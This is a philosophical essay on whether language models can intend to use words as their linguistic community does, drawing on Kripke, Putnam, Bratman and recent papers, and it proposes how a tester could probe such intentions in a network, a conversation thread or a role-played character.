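# Whether a machine can intend to use words as its linguistic community does, and how to test it

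## Words, reference and how language models learn them

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for. "Paris" refers to a city, and "elm" refers to a kind of tree. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about what makes a word refer to something. The dispute became practical when language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write fluent prose, because a network trained only on text has had no direct contact with elms. On one influential view, a speaker's word refers to what other people use it for only if the speaker intends to use it as they do. It remains unsettled whether a machine could have that intention and what evidence would show that it did.

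*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) compares two sentences that look alike. At a picnic, ants wandering through the sand happen to leave tracks that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth about the whole numbers). Giuseppe Peano was an earlier mathematician, and the only sentence Luke has read about him contained this mistake.

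But Luke's error shows that the name in his message refers to Peano, because he could not be wrong about Peano without saying something about him. The ants claimed nothing, so they could not be wrong. A passer-by can read their tracks as a sentence, but then the passer-by supplies the meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. Luke took the name from a text, whose writer took it from other users, and so on back to Peano himself. The ants' tracks in the sand have no such history. What Luke has in mind does little to explain the difference. His one substantial belief about Peano, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, fits Gödel, and Luke could not tell the two men apart. If his beliefs determined whom he was referring to, he would have said something true about Gödel.

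### History and experts

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. The classic case for applying it to names comes from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions the speaker associates with it. The only thing many people know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness theorem. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had actually proved it, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If the description theory were right, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they said "Gödel", and Kripke thought they clearly would not be. He also gave a real example. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the "Peano axioms", which Kripke had heard were first the work of Richard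 Dedekind, but nobody concludes that "Peano" refers to Dedekind when these people use it.

Kripke explained reference by a chain of speakers rather than by descriptions. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of such a chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist, and without remembering where the name came from. The speaker can even misremember the source. Kripke imagined a man who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator but later believes he got it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. The man's word still refers to the orator because the actual chain determines its reference, whatever he believes about that chain.

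Kripke acknowledged that he had a better picture of reference but not yet a theory. A causal chain may well run from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, yet children who use the name probably do not refer to the saint. A theory therefore has to distinguish the chains that carry reference from those that do not, and Kripke's suggestion includes a condition on what the receiver of a name intends.

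For words that stand for kinds of stuff, the standard argument is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers and taps is made of XYZ instead of H2O. Its people speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Before the rise of chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth may share every belief about what they call "water", yet her word refers to H2O and her counterpart's to XYZ. Their beliefs therefore cannot be what fixes the referents. The difference must come from which liquid was there while each community was using the word. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the objection that "water" changed its meaning once chemists had analysed the liquid. They answer that the chemists made a discovery about water, which they could hardly have done if the word had come to mean something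 else.

Putnam's other example comes from ordinary life. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and have the same beliefs about both. Yet if such a speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, her statement is false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Part of the explanation is again the history of the word. Another part is deference, which means letting other people's use determine what one's own word refers to. The ordinary speaker uses "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for, and relies on them to recognise beeches.

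These arguments rest on judgements about what people would be saying in mostly invented situations, and a reader who does not share the judgement about Schmidt has little other reason to accept them. They make it hard to believe that a speaker's descriptions always fix the referent, but they do much less to show what makes a history the right sort of history. History and deference are also harder to combine than the elm example suggests, because a word can have a history without its user doing anything about it, whereas deferring seems to be something that a speaker does, or is at least ready to do.

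### What an intention is

If deferring involves an intention, it matters what intentions are. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account of intention is influential, argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that an intention is not merely some combination of desires and beliefs. On his account, people make plans, and intentions are typically parts of those plans and play a role that desires and beliefs do not.

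Suppose a woman intends to catch the night train to Vienna on Friday. Her intention settles whether to go, and it lasts. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes a plan as something that a person needs a special reason to give up. The intention also gives her further problems to solve, such as how to get a ticket and reach the station, and rules out some options, such as accepting a dinner invitation for Friday evening. Desires need not work this way. Bratman remarks that he could, without being irrational, want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. Intending both would be irrational, because plans are useful for coordinating what a person does over time and with other people, and plans that cannot all succeed don't do this. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017),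 Bratman asks why consistency, coherence between means and ends, and stability over time should count as norms of rationality at all.

Bratman also argues that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that very thing. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying in each to hit a target with a missile. He knows the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both, and because both games are hard, he sensibly tries for both targets. Suppose he hits the first target through skill, in just the way he was trying to. He has hit it intentionally. If that meant he intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and he would irrationally have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. But he is not being irrational, so he can hit the target intentionally without having intended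 to hit it. Even clearly purposeful behaviour therefore leaves some doubt about which intention lies behind it.

Bratman starts from plans for the future, but people seldom plan ahead to use a word such as "elm" correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that a person can wave an arm intentionally without planning to, and it distinguishes intentions for the future from the intention in an action already under way. In most conversations, an intention about words would have to be either of this unplanned kind or a standing readiness that shows itself whenever the word comes up.

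It would usually be implicit too. An explicit intention is one that its holder can put into words, as when a student resolves to mean by "mass" whatever physicists mean by it. An implicit intention guides behaviour though its holder may be unable to state it. An unplanned intention can still be explicit, since someone who waves on impulse can say afterwards that she meant to wave. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of a small child who refers to things successfully, and may have some implicit grasp of belonging to a group of speakers, but cannot say anything sensible about reference or communities. A definition of intention that only a philosophically articulate adult could meet would exclude most of the speakers the theory is meant to cover. If the holder need not state the intention, other evidence is needed. Bratman's marks can be used to test for it, by checking whether the alleged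 intention persists, shapes the choice of means and excludes what conflicts with it.

### How a language model turns text into more text

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how GPT models work. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It doesn't always cut where a linguist would. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

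The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called self-attention adjusts a token's vector based on the tokens before it. For example, self-attention can update the vector for "it" with information from the earlier noun that "it" stands for. Older systems gave "bank" a single vector whether the text was about rivers or money, but in a current model the context can give the two uses different vectors.

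At the end of the stack the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Before training, the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, are random, so its predictions are worthless. Developers then feed it passages from books, websites, articles and computer code. Given "The cat is on the", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then changes the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows in the passage more probable. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens.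 This procedure rewards agreement with the way people use words, since a model that put "beech" where people write "elm" would predict their sentences badly. It does not explicitly reward truth or politeness.

A model at this stage continues texts but is not yet much of an assistant. A common next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model's parameters so that its answers earn higher ratings. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed, so when a deployed model seems to pick up a new task in the middle of a conversation, the change is in its input text.

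The model usually writes by sampling. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the three-token example, the most probable token would be drawn about two times in three. The same request can therefore produce different words, so a single answer is weak evidence of anything settled in the model.

### From Peano to the model's "Peano"

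Suppose that a model's training text includes the sentence that misled Luke, and that the model later produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". A sceptic will say that the model has only ever received strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the point about shapes but deny that it settles whether the model can refer to Peano. People wrote the strings in the training text, unlike the ants' tracks, and those people were referring to Peano. Such a history can fix what a word refers to even when the word's user, like Luke, has no access to that history.

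They describe Izzy to show that isolation from the world does not in itself prevent reference. Izzy has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages through it. When he writes about Peano, most people would say that he refers to Peano, although he has only ever had text. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and it is natural to suppose that he means it. He is a person with aims who has joined a conversation. His case therefore supports the claim that reference is possible in extreme isolation, but does not show that it is possible without intentions.

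Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, and they have changed how they state the decisive condition. In their preprint (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023), they traced the difference between Luke and the ants to Luke's membership of a linguistic community, the people whose shared use of a word fixes what it conventionally stands for. The published version emphasises the causal and historical chain behind the word itself. A chain of some kind plainly reaches the model through its training text, but membership may require more, perhaps including some willingness to go along with the other members. Is it enough that the model's words come from people who referred with them, or must the model also intend to continue those people's usage?

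## Stating the hypothesis: which intention, and whose

Kripke attached a condition to his picture of names passing from speaker to speaker. Whoever receives a name must intend, when he learns it, "to use it with the same reference as ...". In Kripke's example, he would fail this condition if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. A causal chain would still connect his use of the name to the French emperor, since he would not have thought of the name otherwise, but he would be referring to the aardvark.

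The condition does not account for "Santa Claus", since children presumably intend to use that name as their parents do. So the intention is at most one requirement for reference.

Putnam held a similar view. In *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, Kipper and Soysal quote a passage where he lists two intentions that he and Kripke had appealed to, the intention to preserve a word's reference along the historical chain and the intention to cooperate with other people in fixing what words refer to. These intentions can give a word different referents, though most learners never have to choose between them. Suppose Luke's logic tutor has a private habit of calling Gödel "Peano". Luke is talking about Gödel if he intends to use the name as his tutor does, but about Peano if he intends to use it as mathematicians do.

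A language model got the name from the text of an enormous number of writers, who do not all use words alike. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model might belong to many linguistic communities at once, and that this might leave the reference of its words partly indeterminate, though they add that people face the same problem on a smaller scale. So anyone who claims that a model intends to use a word as its community does has to say which community they mean.

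If Kripke's condition holds and machines cannot intend anything, the chain stops at the machine. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) objects along these lines that no "intentional repetitions on the part of the machine" link a chatbot's words to its training text. How serious this objection is depends on how much of an intention the condition requires.

### Thick and thin intentions

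Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish thick and thin versions of the claim that reference depends on intention. On the thick version, a speaker's word refers to something if and only if she intends the word for whatever fits some cluster of her substantive beliefs about that thing. Luke is a counterexample. He wants his message to be true, so in this sense he intends "Peano" for whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. But the name still refers to Peano. They conclude that thick intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

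"Not sufficient" needs a qualification. Kripke conceded that a person can resolve to mean by "Gödel" whoever proved the incompleteness theorem, and can stick to it. If Schmidt proved the theorem, this person refers to Schmidt. Kipper and Soysal build on this concession because denying it would mean that speakers have no control over what their own words mean. If Luke had resolved to use "Peano" in this way, he would be talking about Gödel. He would send the same message as the ordinary Luke, but the two would respond differently to news that the man everyone calls Peano never proved the theorem. The ordinary Luke would retract the message, while the resolute Luke would insist that it was still true in his sense of the name.

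On the thin version, the speaker intends her word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. She needs no beliefs about Peano's life or work to do this. Mandelkern and Linzen again distinguish two forms. The demanding form requires the speaker to think something like "I'm using this name for whoever my community uses it for". They reject it because most people routinely refer to things without thinking about reference or communities. The undemanding form, which a small child can meet, requires only that the speaker implicitly represent herself as belonging to a community of speakers and implicitly intend to conform to its use.

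Even the undemanding form requires a machine both to know how the community uses a word and to treat that usage as a standard for its own words. A linguist can know in detail how the speakers of a dialect use a word without speaking the dialect or wanting to. Similarly, a network that predicts how people use "Peano" has at least something like the linguist's knowledge, but it might not treat that usage as a standard for its own words.

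Mandelkern and Linzen think that ants clearly fail the undemanding form, that Luke clearly meets it, and that models are a hard case, which they leave open. In favour of models, they mention that people readily describe a robotic arm as intending to pick up a cup, and that models may well learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps to predict the next word. Neither consideration is strong. People may be speaking loosely about robotic arms, and representing other people's intentions is different from having one. Against models, someone might argue that they lack something intending requires, such as consciousness, a theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others), a representation of oneself or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen do not try to settle that dispute, but they warn against demanding more of a model than of a child. It is fair not to require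 a model to be more articulate than a child, but it is in doubt whether models have aims at all, while nobody seriously doubts that children do.

Kipper and Soysal give a more definite account of implicit intention. On their definition, a speaker intends to use a word for all and only the things with some property if and only if she is disposed to adjust her confidence in the thoughts she expresses with that word to any information she has about those things. Their example is Carla, who uses "Gödel" for the person whom her community calls "Gödel". When she learns that this person won the Einstein Award in 1951, she becomes just as confident that Gödel won it. If she then learns that the winner wore glasses, she concludes that Gödel wore glasses. She still intends the name for the person called "Gödel" and not for whoever won the award, because if she found out that someone else had won it,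 she would stop applying news about the winner to Gödel but would go on applying news about the person called "Gödel".

An intention of this kind can be implicit, and a tester can look for the pattern in a speaker's responses. But the definition is much weaker than Bratman's account of intention, because a disposition to revise one's beliefs in a certain way need not settle any practical question or rule out other options. The definition also mentions confidence and thoughts, so someone who denies that models have either will not accept that a matching pattern in a model's answers amounts to an intention.

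### What the intention is about, and when a speaker needs it

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch notes that Kripke's condition leaves open both what the speaker must intend and when she must intend it.

There are three answers to the question of what a speaker must intend when she uses a name. Philosophers call an intention *de re* if it concerns a particular thing and *de dicto* if it concerns whatever fits a description. A student who wants to see the head of department about a form has a *de dicto* wish, because anyone who held the post would do. If she wants to see her old friend, who happens to be the head, her wish is *de re*. The *de re* answer requires the speaker to intend to use the name for a particular person, who is in fact the person others use it for. The *de dicto* answer requires her to intend to use it for the person others use it for, whoever that is. The third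 answer requires only that she not intend to use the name differently from others.

Each answer can apply to the moment when the speaker learns the name or to every later use, so there are six possible conditions. The table applies them to Luke's "Peano" and to the aardvark owner's "Napoleon", which is treated here as an attempt to use the emperor's name in the ordinary way.

| Condition | Luke's "Peano" | The aardvark's "Napoleon" | What a machine would need |
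|---|---|---|---|
| A particular person, when learning | Doubtful: Luke cannot tell Peano from Gödel | Fails: the owner has the animal in mind | During training, a state directed at Peano himself |
| A particular person, at every use | Doubtful, for the same reason | Fails whenever he calls the animal | The same state, at work each time it writes the name |
| Whomever others refer to, when learning | Met, if Luke takes the name over from the article | Fails: this is Kripke's own case | During training, an aim of continuing the writers' usage |
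| Whomever others refer to, at every use | Met only if a standing readiness counts | Fails when he calls the animal, but not when he discusses Waterloo | An aim of following others' usage, at work each time it writes the name |
| No contrary intention, when learning | Met | Fails: he decides on a new bearer | Nothing, if it cannot form intentions |
| No contrary intention, at every use | Met until Luke decides to redefine the name | Fails while he keeps to his decision | Nothing, unless it can form an intention to redefine the name |

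Koch rejects the *de re* requirement both for learning a name and for using it. Kripke meant his theory to cover speakers who cannot identify the person they are talking about, and a *de re* requirement would exclude many of them. Koch also thinks it is too much to require a *de dicto* intention at every use, because people use names more or less automatically. When he tells someone about Obama, he may intend to tell them something, but he need not intend to use "Obama" as the people he got it from did. His own view combines two of the six conditions. A human speaker needs the *de dicto* intention when she learns the name, and after that she need only form no contrary one. Koch assumes that models have no intentions at all, and argues that the way they are built plays the role these conditions play for humans.

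Kipper and Soysal object to the view that the intention matters only at the time of learning. They use Tyler Burge's example of a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Suppose the patient at first defers to medical experts but later decides to use "arthritis" for a wider condition that includes inflamed muscles. He can surely do so, but it seems he couldn't if only his intention at the time of learning mattered. Koch replies that a contrary intention can change a word's reference at any time, but this doesn't mean that a conforming intention has to accompany every use that keeps the reference the same. This is a correct answer to the patient's case.

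But Kipper and Soysal also argue that there is no stable position in between. They suppose that the aardvark owner, whom they call Fritz, learns that the animal on the lead is not the one he named "Napoleon". If he stops believing that he is walking Napoleon, he still intends to keep to the original naming. If he goes on believing it, he is treating the naming as irrelevant, and the name as he uses it has changed its reference. He must do one or the other, so on their view he must have some intention about the matter.

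The argument depends on Kipper and Soysal's definition of intention as a disposition to revise beliefs. By that definition, Koch's automatic speaker, who gives "Obama" no thought but would accept correction about who bears the name, has the intention all along. For human speakers, then, the disagreement is largely about what to call an intention. The choice of definition matters more for machines. A pocket calculator satisfies the last two conditions in the table because it has never intended to use "Napoleon" for an aardvark, so satisfying them is no evidence that a machine intends to use words as its community does. Kipper and Soysal's definition would require the machine to respond to information in the right way.

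It is also harder to say when a machine learns a name than when Luke does. A network learns to use a name gradually, and it is not obvious at what stage of training it could form an intention about the name. Learning within a conversation is easier to date. If a user mentions her neighbour Mrs Lindqvist, the model receives the name with that message and can use it in its reply. Koch points out that any reference acquired this way would stay within that chat. A researcher studying an intention at the time of learning would do better to introduce a new name in a conversation than to ask about Peano.

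### Communicative intentions and speaker's reference

A deferential intention concerns the relation between a speaker's word and other people's use of it. With a communicative intention, the speaker intends an audience to grasp her meaning by recognising that she means it, an idea that goes back to Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957). Mandelkern and Linzen cite Grice in connection with their thin version. The two intentions are easy to confuse because people usually have both in conversation.

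They can occur separately. If Luke copies "Peano" into a notebook to memorise it, he intends the name for whomever logicians use it for, but he isn't trying to tell anybody anything. The aardvark owner who shouts "Napoleon is in the kitchen!" certainly wants his family to understand him, and he is not following the historians' use of the name. (Once the family has adopted the name, he may be following theirs.)

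In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch retells a case of John Searle's that separates them in another way. Italian troops in the Second World War capture an American soldier, who tries to pass for a German by reciting the only line of German he remembers, a line of verse about the land where the lemon trees bloom. He doesn't know what it means, but he intends the sounds to count as a German sentence, and Koch argues that without this intention they would only resemble one. Yet the soldier isn't trying to ask his captors about lemon trees. He hopes they will conclude that he is German.

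The two intentions require different evidence. If a model rewords an explanation until a confused user follows it, that is some evidence that the model aims to be understood. But this behavior doesn't show whether the model would let botanists settle what its word "beech" refers to.

Kripke drew a further distinction, between semantic reference and speaker's reference. Suppose Luke mistakes a portrait of Gödel for one of Peano and says that Peano looks cold. The semantic referent is the person the name stands for, which is still Peano. The speaker's referent is the person Luke has in mind on this occasion, the man in the portrait, who is Gödel. Luke is wrong about who is in the portrait, but he does not intend to depart from ordinary usage.

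The terms are slightly misleading, because both kinds of reference involve intentions. Koch, following Kripke, says that semantic reference depends on a general intention to use the name as the people one got it from do, whereas speaker's reference depends on a specific intention about whom one is talking about now. Kipper and Soysal make the same distinction. The deferential intention is the general one, and Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, confine their claims to semantic reference. Koch adds that models might produce words with semantic reference but have no speaker's reference, or that the two might always coincide for models. He leans towards the second possibility but does not argue for it.

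A single wrong name therefore proves little. A model that writes "Peano" in the middle of a biography of Gödel may have made a slip like Luke's in front of the portrait. The model would provide stronger evidence if it kept using "Peano" for Gödel after learning that nobody else does.

The hypothesis is that a system H has, at a time T, a general and usually implicit intention to use a word W for whatever a community C uses it for. T may be when H learns W or whenever H uses it. The word, community and time are fairly easy to choose, but the system is harder.

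### What would hold the intention

When Luke sends a message, he is the one who intends something by it. When a chatbot sends one, any intention behind it could belong to the trained network, whose parameters many users share; to the particular conversation, which may last ten minutes; or to the character that the replies portray, usually a polite assistant. An intention might belong to one of these without belonging to the others.

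David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that people are talking to something bound to a conversation, which he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the alternatives that Chalmers considers. One is the model itself, but it is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Another is a particular piece of hardware, but one machine serves many users and a single chat can move between machines. A third is a "virtual instance", one running copy of the model, spread over several machines during a chat. But the provider can switch to another model mid-conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

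That leaves the thread, a series of processing steps linked by memory. One step succeeds another if it receives the record of the conversation so far, including the latest message and reply. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports Chalmers's comparison of the thread to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which customers easily treat as one cart even though it also depends on machines in different places.

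Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. He does not claim that threads have beliefs in the full sense. One could define a quasi-intention similarly. Chalmers admits that it takes little to have such states, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them too, and Congdon complains that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would also qualify. If the hypothesis were only that a model has a deferential quasi-intention, a few suitably deferential answers might be enough to confirm it. A more interesting hypothesis would also require some of Bratman's marks of intention, such as persistence and the exclusion of conflicting options.

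*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that it is plausible that characters, too, have beliefs, desires and intentions. Citing work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, the paper uses "character" for the person-like things that models role-play. Developers can specify a character in an instruction placed before the conversation, and further training can give a model a default one. The argument relies on Daniel Dennett's view that something has mental states if attributing them makes its behaviour efficiently and reliably predictable in a way that lower-level descriptions do not. The paper contrasts characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, because attributing moods to the ball does not help anyone predict what it will do.

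Keeling and Street argue against Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the lasting partner a user seems to have in a chat is an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of one conversation, and Birch holds that only a written record connects those steps. Keeling and Street reply that he is mistakenly looking for the character's mind inside the network. They think the mind arises in the exchange between the network and the user, so it does not matter how many machines take part.

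Keeling and Street's own comparison with Dungeons & Dragons shows where their proposal is vulnerable. Two friends play a ruthless queen and a bard, and an onlooker can predict much of the game by attributing desires to these characters. But Keeling and Street deny that the characters have minds, because the onlooker can explain the game better by referring to the players. They reject the parallel explanation for chatbots, in which the network has a mind and the character does not. Someone who thinks the network's states explain the replies better will disagree, and so will anyone who rejects Dennett's view, which Keeling and Street assume without defending.

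Shanahan's own account makes it harder to speak of *the* character. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) says that a model role-plays a whole distribution of characters at once. His later *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that such systems can take on an endless variety of personas, given suitable prompts. The same opening can therefore continue in the voice of a careful scholar or a bluffer, depending partly on which tokens the software samples.

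These choices affect how to read a result. Suppose a tester opens 100 new chats with the same instructions. In each, the model calls an elm a beech, and the tester says a botanist disagrees. The model defers in 90 chats and insists in ten. If the trained network holds the intention, the tester has 100 observations of one subject, which defers about nine times in ten. If each thread holds its own intention, she has one observation of each of 100 subjects, and she doesn't yet know whether any of them would keep deferring. If a character holds it, she first has to decide whether the same character was speaking in all 100 chats.

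To test the network, she must keep its weights fixed. She should vary the instructions widely, because an intention of the network's ought to appear across many of the characters it plays. She also needs to account for chance differences between replies, either by sampling many of them or by reading the probabilities the network gives to possible next tokens. An ordinary chat application is poorly suited to this. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 send different messages to different internal models, so she may not know which network has answered. She would also have to decide whether she is testing one subject or several. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes a passage in which Shanahan describes a view that locates the self in the underlying model but counts each running instance as a separate candidate.

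If the subject is a thread, the tester has to keep the record of the conversation fixed, including the tokens already drawn, since they are now part of the thread's memory. A new chat would be a new subject. Bratman's mark of persistence therefore has to show up within a single conversation, for instance in whether the model still uses "beech" as the botanist does thirty messages later. On Chalmers's definition, a thread could survive a change of weights, but a tester who allowed this could not tell whether a change in usage came from the conversation or from the new network. One advantage of threads over human subjects is that the tester can copy the record and put a different challenge to each copy, with the same past behind both.

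When the hypothesis is about a character, the instructions matter most, along with any training that has shaped a default personality. If Keeling and Street are right that the user helps to produce the character, the tester's messages must also follow a script. The tester should vary the weights, since a character that two different networks can play should keep its intentions in both. Sampling needs care, because an unlikely token drawn early in a reply may bring in a different character.

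The aardvark example shows that the verdict can differ between a character and the network playing it. Suppose the instructions describe an eccentric zoologist who uses "Napoleon" only for his pet aardvark, and the model plays him consistently. The zoologist has a contrary intention about the name, if he has any intentions at all, but the same network uses "Napoleon" for the emperor in other chats. If the instructions instead describe a scrupulous lexicographer, every line may defer to common usage because such a person would, which is little evidence of what the network does when it plays anyone else.

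The timing of the intention also narrows the choice. Kripke asked for an intention at the time of learning, and the network learns a word like "Peano" during training. No conversation has begun by then, and the assistant character usually takes shape only in a later stage of training. A thread or a character could meet Kripke's condition for Mrs Lindqvist's name, which first appears during the conversation. But either would have to take over "Peano" from the network, much as Luke took it over from the article.

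## Whether words mean anything without the intention

Suppose a tester finds no sign that a model intends to use "Peano" as mathematicians do. If Kripke's condition is right, the model's "Peano" does not refer to Peano. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that this would be awkward, because readers could not strictly call anything in a machine-written biography of Peano true or false. Other philosophers think words can refer without the intention. On their view, the tester has learned something about the model, but not whether its words refer.

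### Bats, boots and red glasses

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from the premises that an utterance has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions and that language models lack these intentions. The first premise is about speakers in general and could be true even if the second is false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and the sentence doesn't show which she means. If Sita believes that the animal is stuck and speaks to express that belief, then that is what she has said. They then suppose that the thing in the window is sports equipment. Everyone except Sita can see this, so they take her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has still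 said something false. If so, her intention outweighs her listeners' most reasonable interpretation.

Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Even if each pronoun refers to Sita or Maya, the second sentence has four readings, because either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. Most readers will assume that Maya is wearing her own. But if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, they will easily take Sita to be wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct, and that without it there is no fact about what the speaker said.

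These examples support requiring specific intentions, which is different from requiring deference. Sita could intend to use every word exactly as other English speakers do and still not have settled which kind of bat she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example "There is something in the boot" is closer to deference. In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the luggage space of a car, so what Sita says depends on which community she is following. But they think that in Toronto, among Canadians, she cannot assert the sentence with the car in mind, because she has no reason to expect her audience to recognise what she intends.

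Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case in which Sita passes on someone else's meaning. She overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, does not know which kind of bat, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report gets its content from the earlier speaker's intention, and she may not know what that content is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but the case shows that the intention that determines which kind of bat is meant need not be the speaker's own.

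### From ambiguous words to all words

Many words are not ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye also offer a more general argument. A word in itself is only a sound or a row of marks, and David Lewis pointed out that infinitely many possible languages could give the same marks different meanings. Conventions determine which meaning the marks have in English, and these conventions are arbitrary and change, as they did for "awful" and "bully". People who want to communicate must converge on one interpretation, and the speaker's intention ties an utterance to one set of conventions rather than another, as with "boot". If this is right, even a word with only one meaning in English needs an intention behind it.

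The last step is doubtful. The number of possible languages shows that something must determine which one a speaker is using, but not that her intention must be what determines it. People currently use "boot" according to two different conventions, so she may well need an intention to choose between them. But no community uses "pneumonia" for teaspoons, and it is hard to see why she would need an intention to exclude a convention that nobody has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker must "latch on to" a particular set of conventions, which requires beliefs about what the word means and how other people will take it. This is a fair description of how people talk, but having learned the word from people who follow the convention might connect her to it just as well.

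*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) adopts Emma Borg's distinction between what it takes to start a convention and what it takes to follow one. Perhaps no convention could begin unless somebody intended a sign to have a certain meaning, but that wouldn't mean every later speaker needs an intention in order to follow the convention. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that words would mean nothing in a world without intentions, they could be wrong about what a new user of an existing word must have.

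In the argument about ambiguous words, the bat in the window shows only that Sita's intention prevails when it conflicts with what her surroundings suggest. This leaves open whether the surroundings can settle what a word means when there is no intention. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal, futurism, on which events after an utterance, such as the rest of the conversation, can determine what a word in it referred to. If a text goes on to say that the bat flapped its wings, a futurist can hold that "bat" stood for the animal all along.

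Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably answer that the later sentence only tells readers which interpretation is most useful to them. They likewise hold that chatbots seem to make sense because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an *ersatz* meaning. The example of Sita cannot settle this disagreement, because Sita has intentions. The first premise is convincing about people who have to choose between live meanings of a word, but much less convincing as a claim that every meaningful word needs an intention from whoever produces it.

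### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Another argument for requiring the intention starts from the word histories that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag gives the name "naïve externalism" to the view that a word's history is enough to make it refer. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but they treat it as a promising route to the conclusion that models' words refer. Ostertag asks whether it can explain why "water" refers to H2O.

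Ostertag uses a contrastive account of explanation, on which "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?" and the context supplies Q. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Suppose that John has paresis while José and Maryan do not, and that only John had untreated syphilis. His syphilis explains why he fell ill and they didn't, but it would not explain why he fell ill when another untreated patient stayed well. Following Peter Lipton, Ostertag says that a good answer must cite a difference maker, which is a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

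The history of "water" can explain why people on Earth use the word for H2O and not for Twin Earth's XYZ, because only H2O is part of that history. But being part of that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every molecule of H2O contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen is part of the word's history too. Going back to when somebody first named the liquid doesn't help, because oxygen was also present then.

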